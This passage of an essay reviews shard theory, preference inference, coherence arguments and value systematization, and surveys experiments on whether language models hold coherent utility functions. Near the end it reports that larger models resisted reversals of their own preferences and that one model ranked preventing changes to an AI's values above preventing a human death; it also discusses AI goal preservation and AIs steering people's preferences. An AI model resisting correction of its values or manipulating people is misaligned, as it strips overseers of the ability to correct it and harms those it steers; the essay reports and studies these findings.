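Preferring the simplest explanation would not rule out the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. The absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible, because each needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation needs much more detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the explanation would have to specify by how much. Even if an AI did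 find a sensible pair, reversing the sign of both the wants and the planner would produce another pair of almost the same length that gives the same behaviour, but in which the person wants the opposite of everything.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, and their results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. But the sign reversal alone shows that simplicity isn't enough to identify the sensible pair. They conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

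Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, *resource rationality*, which is that apparently irrational behaviour is a sensible use of limited time and thought. For example, someone may act from habit because planning would take too long. This assumption would make the absurd pairs much less plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and thought it extremely hard to carry out.

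Shard theory could also help because it concerns what happens in the brain as well as behaviour. If neuroscientists found that a circuit responding to immediate money had tipped the choice towards the $500, an AI could dismiss the idea that the person secretly hates money. But the AI couldn't infer from this finding whether to respect that circuit's influence or correct for it. Every such influence counts as a value in shard theory, so classing this one as a value wouldn't settle the question.

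Asking people what they want provides more evidence, but as the counterexamples to "maximise joy" showed, people can't list all their values in advance. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that an AI could still infer values people never mention from the ones it knows. For example, the paper's author, Paul de Font-Reaulx, has never shown by his behaviour that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone can infer it because a scorpion threatens his health, which he obviously values.

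That works when a new value serves an old one, but less well when an influence serves none of the person's other aims. Nobody could deduce from the shopper's views on health that they would give in at the sight of sweets.

### Pigeons that finish what they started

Behavioural economists usually treat reversals like these as biases. Pope and Turner conjecture that many biases are by-products of how people learn from reward and of which shards a situation activates. If so, an AI can't expect to find consistent preferences by correcting for biases.

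Pope and Turner had trouble with one bias, the *sunk cost* effect, which is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it, as when someone sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. They cite an experiment with pigeons that seems to go against their account.

Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe, in *Sunk Cost*, trained four pigeons to get food by pecking a green key 30 times or a red key 10 times. Before starting, all four preferred the red key. In other trials, they first had to make some of the green pecks and could then either finish or switch to the red key, which still required only 10 pecks. After 10 green pecks, with 20 to go, they finished 71% of the time on average, though this was not statistically significant with so few birds. After 15, with 15 to go, they finished 89% of the time, which was significant.

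If reward shapes behaviour, the pigeons should have learned to switch, since finishing never got them food sooner and they had at least 30 training sessions to learn this. An AI that inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they like pecking.

The last experiment makes the result less awkward for shard theory. Pattison and colleagues repeated the procedure with four new pigeons, which again tended to finish the green pecks. For four others, they made the number of remaining green pecks random, so the pecks already made didn't predict how many were left. These birds strongly preferred the red key however much they had already pecked. Both groups had put in the same effort, so effort alone can't explain the difference. The first group may have learned that food comes sooner once they are partway through the green pecks, and kept going for that reason. That would be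 a learned influence triggered by context, which is consistent with shard theory. It still doesn't explain why the habit didn't weaken over so many sessions with a quicker option.

### Preferences that people construct when they choose

In a comment on Pope and Turner's post, a reader suggested that shard theory might be a first-principles derivation of *constructed preferences*, an idea from behavioural economics. On this view, people form a ranking when they choose, rather than consulting one they already have. The reader quoted a 2016 paper by the economist Bernheim, who says that he may be worried about money, pleased with a wine and irritated by a mosquito bite without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He weighs these things up only when he has to choose or answer a question, and the weights may depend on the context. He calls "true preferences" fictions, though they may be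 useful in models that treat people *as if* they had them.

A shard theorist replied that the two accounts have much in common. Both reject the idea that people secretly have true preferences or utility functions, and both give context a large role. But Bernheim looks for the contexts in which people choose with good information and draws conclusions from those choices, while shard theory tries to predict which circuits form in the brain and what they will make a person do. The shard theorist also took up the reader's suggestion that shard theory could explain where context-sensitive preferences come from, and recommended studying how people do choose as a way to answer what they *should* choose.

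Bernheim has a more direct method. He first sets aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Suppose Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. A yellow box holds pears and a red box holds apples, but she picks the yellow one because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Nobody who cared about her welfare would insist on giving her the pears. Bernheim then accepts whatever conflicts remain among the other choices. He counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If someone would pay $3 for an object in one setting and $5 in another, and both decisions deserve respect, then the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them, and it has no more precise value.

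Bernheim's method also works for the toy model with the $10 bonus. Suppose the person is choosing between $500 on some day and a different amount the day after. If the later payment is above $510, they prefer it whether they choose on the day or a year ahead. If it is below $500, they reject it both times. At $505 their two decisions conflict, so neither option is better. An AI following Bernheim would know not to take the $100 over the $800, and that it had no basis for choosing between $500 and $505. This seems right to me as a description, but the only guidance it gives the AI in the disputed case is to let the person decide.

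### What an AI could learn instead of a utility function

Much alignment research doesn't yet make these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as health or beauty, then weighs those standards against each other as far as possible, in a way that depends on context, and finally decides. An AI using this model would try to learn that the shopper cares about both taste and health, and how she trades them off at the entrance and at the shelf, rather than look for a single number that sweets are worth to her.

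The model also allows for options that a person can't rank. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where they face a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may not prefer either one, yet not think the two are equally good. A utility function can't represent this because it gives every option a number.

Three hidden stages are harder to infer from behaviour than one hidden function, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people's decisions alone may not be enough to infer the standards they use. They suggest drawing on language models, which learn much of the meaning of words like "helpful" from human text.

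They also question whether an AI with broad responsibilities should aim to satisfy preferences at all, since preferences shift so much. They propose that it instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate these standards. If the shopper had asked a good assistant to leave sweets off her weekly order, it might do so, and check with her before adding them back late one evening.

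Kanwal and Tran go further, because an AI can change the preferences it is trying to learn. Even the wording of a question can change them. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the odds are the same. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how an AI influences people's preferences over time, so that the changes aren't manipulative and people can endorse them on reflection. But somebody must decide which changes are acceptable, and an AI that steers the shopper's tastes for her own good could gain more power over her than one that only sells her sweets.

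Preferences can still be useful. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that inferring preferences from choices is often an acceptable approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a utility function is compact, whereas a complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and offer little guidance in a new situation. Where contexts vary little, a fixed ranking may predict choices well even if nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

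How accurate the approximation must be depends on what the AI can do. As *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* points out, an AI that just picks the next song needs to be accurate about only a narrow range of outcomes. A more capable AI can bring about situations that nobody has faced before, so it has no past choices to go by.

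## Whether a mind that wants dogs and diamonds ends up with one utility function

A person whose choices conflict today might still resolve the conflicts through reflection. If enough reflection always led to a single utility function, an AI could treat that function as what the person really wanted. In an online exchange, a reader raised a version of this idea with Turner, asking whether a mind made of shards would eventually become an expected-utility maximiser, either through a compromise among its shards or because some of them came to dominate the rest.

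Turner largely agreed. He expects a wide range of shard-based minds to settle into maximising expected utility, but he called this a fairly mild claim. He imagined a mind that cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. At work, its dog-shard makes it daydream about dogs, so it does its job badly and gets fewer diamonds and less time for dogs. Both shards would bid for a plan to end the habit, and the mind would end it given enough time and ability to change itself.

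On this view, a mind makes a utility function to evaluate its own decisions, and its existing values influence which one it adopts. In Turner's example, the function's maximum is a universe tiled half with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like ones. A mind that foresaw this result would reject the function, much as the woman with the juice-shard turns down the wire. Any function it did adopt should "add up to normalcy", or at least not be foreseeably weird and bad. The mind also would not work out a policy for every bizarre situation, because it gains most from being consistent in the situations it expects to meet.

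The reader wasn't reassured, because an explicit utility function that fully represented both values seemed the best way to stop the shards from interfering with each other. It would also make merging with other minds easier. But shards may not be capable of choosing a good function, and one that suits an AI's shards might not suit people. Competition could also force AIs to become maximisers before they were ready, just as people find it hard to stop their own AI arms race.

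Turner's argument depends heavily on the word "foreseeably", since it applies only to bad results that the mind predicts before it commits itself. He also set aside the practical problems of self-modification, which he didn't think changed his main conclusion. But they matter here, because a mind that changes itself in a hurry is likely to foresee less.

### An hour at the desk and an hour at home

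Suppose a mind that wants dogs and diamonds has one hour at a desk and one hour at home. The hour at the desk can yield either 3 diamonds or 0.2 units of dog care, and the hour at home can yield either 1 diamond or 1 unit of dog care.

| At the desk | At home | Diamonds | Dog care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daydream about dogs | Prospect for diamonds | 1 | 0.2 |
| Work for diamonds | Prospect for diamonds | 4 | 0 |
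| Work for diamonds | Look after dogs | 3 | 1 |
| Daydream about dogs | Look after dogs | 0 | 1.2 |

A mind that daydreams at the desk and prospects at home could swap the two activities and gain 2 diamonds and 0.8 units of dog care. Its present pattern is *dominated*, meaning another pattern gives it more of both things it wants. This kind of reasoning is called a coherence argument, and it is meant to show that an agent whose choices fit no utility function is wasting something it values.

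None of the other three patterns dominates another, so the mind needs an exchange rate to choose between them. Let one unit of dog care be worth $w$ diamonds. Working at the desk beats daydreaming if $3 > 0.2w$, which means $w < 15$. Prospecting at home beats looking after dogs if $1 > w$. The best pattern is therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
w < 1 &: \text{ always seek diamonds},\\
1 < w < 15 &: \text{ work at the desk, look after dogs at home},\\
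w > 15 &: \text{ always choose dogs}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The wasteful mind acts as if $w$ were above 15 at the desk and below 1 at home. To stop wasting time, it has to use the same $w$ in both places, but any single value will do. A mind with $w = 2$ and a mind with $w = 10$ behave identically at the desk and at home. But in a park where an hour yields either 5 diamonds or 1 unit of dog care, the first looks for diamonds and the second looks after dogs. Both are coherent, and the original mind could have become either, so coherence alone doesn't determine its $w$.

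The third row of the table also supports another reader's objection to shard theory, which is that a mind can behave coherently even when different influences steer it at different times. A mind that seeks diamonds at the desk and dogs at home may well have two shards with separate triggers, but any fixed $w$ between 1 and 15 explains what it does. The reader added that learning would probably reinforce the habit of thinking about coherence, since that habit stops the mind from giving up resources for nothing.

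However, the argument against daydreaming works only if the mind cares about nothing but dogs and diamonds. If it also values a break from work, the swap takes away something it values, and daydreaming is no longer dominated. People care about many such things, so it is hard to prove that anyone's habits are wasteful by their own standards.

### Where reflection starts

*Reflective endorsement* means wanting, on reflection, to keep a given value as part of oneself. It might determine $w$, which coherence can't do, if the mind asked itself which exchange rate it would be glad to have.

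In this example, though, the answer depends on the rate the mind already has. Suppose the mind with $w = 2$ considers switching to $w = 10$. It predicts that it would then spend its hour in the park with dogs, which by its present rate is worth 2 instead of 5, so it endorses its present rate and doesn't switch. The mind with $w = 10$ endorses its own rate for the same kind of reason, since switching to 2 would mean giving up an hour worth 10 for one worth 5.

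The wasteful mind starts with no single exchange rate between dogs and diamonds. It may decide always to choose dogs if it thinks about the question at the desk, where it values dogs highly, or always to seek diamonds if it thinks about it at home. Either decision would end the waste, and the mind would endorse it afterwards.

People also have values about what kind of person to be, and these could change $w$. Someone who admires devoted dog owners may want to care about dogs more than they do now. But shard theory treats that admiration as another learned influence, stronger in some contexts than in others. The person could reflect in many settings and combine the results, but they would have to decide how much each setting should count.

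Turner faced a similar question in October 2022, after sketching how training might produce an AI that makes diamonds. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, replied in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that only some of the AI's shards would concern diamonds, and that he saw no argument that reflection would lead it to maximise diamonds in particular. Turner answered that an AI motivated mainly by diamonds would want to stay that way, because it would avoid plans it knew would weaken its interest in them. The same reasoning keeps the mind with $w = 2$ from switching. It explains why a dominant value might last, but it doesn't predict what an evenly divided mind would become.

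### Simpler values that absorb the old ones

So far the mind has kept both values and only adjusted the rate at which it trades one for the other. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a more drastic change, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might then decide that it is only a means to welfare, and start lying whenever that would increase welfare.

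Ngo thinks two pressures determine how far this goes. Simplicity favours the broader value, while *conservatism*, the tendency to preserve existing values and goals, resists it. Most people care more about conservatism than simplicity, which is why they aren't utilitarians. The pressure towards simplicity also varies by subject. For example, people rarely feel a need to systematise their taste in food. Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be even more conservative than people, because larger networks have less need to simplify. He accepts that the whole account is speculative.

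It isn't obvious what broader value could cover both dogs and diamonds, but another process that Ngo describes could remove one of the two values. If an agent absorbs all but one of its values into a single principle, keeping the leftover value adds disproportionate complexity, so the agent may drop it. A mind that cared about dogs, cats, friends and diamonds might become coherent by coming to value the welfare of living things and losing interest in diamonds.

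A commenter objected that a mind that wants X, Y and Z has no reason to switch to wanting W just because W is a simple rule that generates all three. At most, the mind would use W as a shortcut and check now and then that it still served X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to preserve exactly. For example, someone may believe that it is right to pull a lever that diverts a trolley onto one person, that it is wrong to push someone onto the tracks, and that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. These rules give no clear answer when they conflict, and a capable mind would try to repair them.

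This is a good reason to expect some change, but not to expect the change to end in one simple value. Another commenter pointed out that a person can settle a conflict by adding an exception, as expert chess players do when their rules become more detailed and harder to state. For the mind in the park, the exception might be "dogs at home, diamonds everywhere else", which is no simpler than the values it had before.

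The AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis tried to reconcile shards with a deeper value they share. Suppose someone has learned to be on guard when they hear crunching sounds in a forest at night. They work out that this keeps predators from surprising them. They compare it with other habits, such as escaping from fights they can't win, and conclude that they want to avoid death. Combined with making their loved ones happy and gathering resources for the tribe, this becomes a concern for human prosperity. Ruthenis thinks the process continues until one goal covers everything. He later suggested that shards wouldn't necessarily lead to this but training would, because a mind with the right overall goal could work out suitable habits for any new environment.

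Turner didn't see why the shards would lose control to the part of the mind that does this reasoning. He also asked what the combined goal would be for a network with a diamond-shard and an ice-cream-shard. The forest example has a weakness here, because its habits fit together only in that they all help a person survive, and habits that grew from unrelated rewards may have no common purpose.

Even people who find shard theory useful don't all expect shards to last. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, an online discussion, one participant wrote that the theory describes current language models fairly well, but that more intelligence and reflection would by default turn them into maximisers. Another was unsure whether the theory is supposed to hold after the more goal-directed shards have taken over.

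### Two influences in a maze

Ngo complained that shard theorists were so keen to refute the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner conceded that there was a substantial gap. He had been writing pseudocode for how a mind made of shards might plan and reflect, but he got stuck, burned out, and turned to experiments at the end of 2022.

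The main result came from the 2023 study of the maze-solving agent with two influences on its movements. Turner and his colleagues also changed the activity inside its network. They recorded how this activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, then subtracted that difference while the agent chose its moves. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the right. In another experiment, they set a single internal value to 5.5 at a chosen point, and the agent often went to the matching place in the maze.

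Removing one influence while leaving the other in place gives much better evidence of separate parts than watching the agent's route does. But the network can't reflect on its goals or change itself, so the study gives no evidence about whether shards would eventually merge.

In October 2024 Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct, though he wished he had called it a "frame" instead of a theory. He thought it fit chatbots less naturally than systems that act as agents, because it is harder to guess what a chatbot's shards would be.

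### Language models asked to choose between outcomes

Most of the recent evidence about coherence nevertheless comes from language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 of them pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. How reliably a model picks $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between their averages, measured in units of their combined spread:

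$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The probability of picking $x$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $z$. It is 50% when the averages are equal and about 84% when $z = 1$.

The function fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes, compared with a quarter for random choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, much as the mind with $w = 2$ declines to switch to $w = 10$.

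These results are evidence against the idea that anything trained on conflicting material must have incoherent preferences. But Mazeika and colleagues combined answers across repeated questions and treated the remaining inconsistency as noise. Shard theory predicts that preferences vary with context, so a test of the theory has to vary the context deliberately.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, did this with five models and 50 outcomes. They asked the models to make the same choices with no stated task and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's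 values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no stated task.

Exchange rates, which correspond to $w$, also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that spread would arise by chance, since noisy estimates differ even when the true rate stays the same. But in a separate experiment on ranking countries, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effect of context with the effects of simpler changes for one model. Context made a significant difference in 37% of tests, rewording the question in 10%, and changing the randomness of the model's answers in 5%, about what chance would produce.

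A shift of 2.47 isn't always wasteful. In the desk-and-home example, the mind wastes nothing unless its rate changes by a factor of more than 15, because a unit of dog care means giving up 15 diamonds at the desk and 1 at home. A shift of 2.47 would cause waste only between places where those amounts were closer together. It is also unclear whether the models' preferences changed at all. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say, and the experiment didn't distinguish this from a change in preferences.

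*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger effect when it gave 82 models a voting problem in two logically equivalent wordings. One option was chosen in 4.3% of responses with one wording and 68.8% with the other. Unlike in the juice case, the facts and outcomes stayed the same, but the models could still have had a constant utility function. The result of a vote depended on how many others voted the same way, so a wording that stressed cooperation could make a model expect more of it and choose differently without valuing anything differently.

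Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a test that doesn't depend on expectations about others. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model should prefer an improved version to a given alternative at least as often as it prefers the version before it. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed for 41.3% of the sequences. The test is strict, because a sequence fails even if the preference rate drops only from 50% to 48% at one step.

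Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's score to 58.6% and the smallest model in the family's score from 25.3% to 58.2%. Larger models weren't consistently more coherent, which conflicts with the trend in *Utility Engineering*. The improvement from reasoning weakly supports Turner's expectation that a mind with time to think will remove some of its inconsistencies. The support is weak because the models were thinking about one answer at a time, not revising their values.

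Coherent answers may also have little to do with what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and these functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays and do other tasks, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since urging them to try harder produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. They ranked outcomes consistently but didn't work harder for the ones they ranked highly, unlike a baby whose juice-shard makes it reach for juice.

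*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tests preferences through real tasks instead of through descriptions of outcomes. It cites another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in the preferences models reveal through their choices.

These experiments provide very little evidence about people. Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, so a consistent ranking of outcomes may reflect what people usually write about them. That training is nothing like a childhood in which sugar, smiles and pain reinforce different habits in different places. To test Turner's prediction on people, researchers would have to ask them to trade the same goods in several settings, show them where their exchange rates conflicted and give them time to think. If people who began reflecting in different settings ended up with the same rate, that would be evidence that their preference doesn't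 depend on the starting setting.
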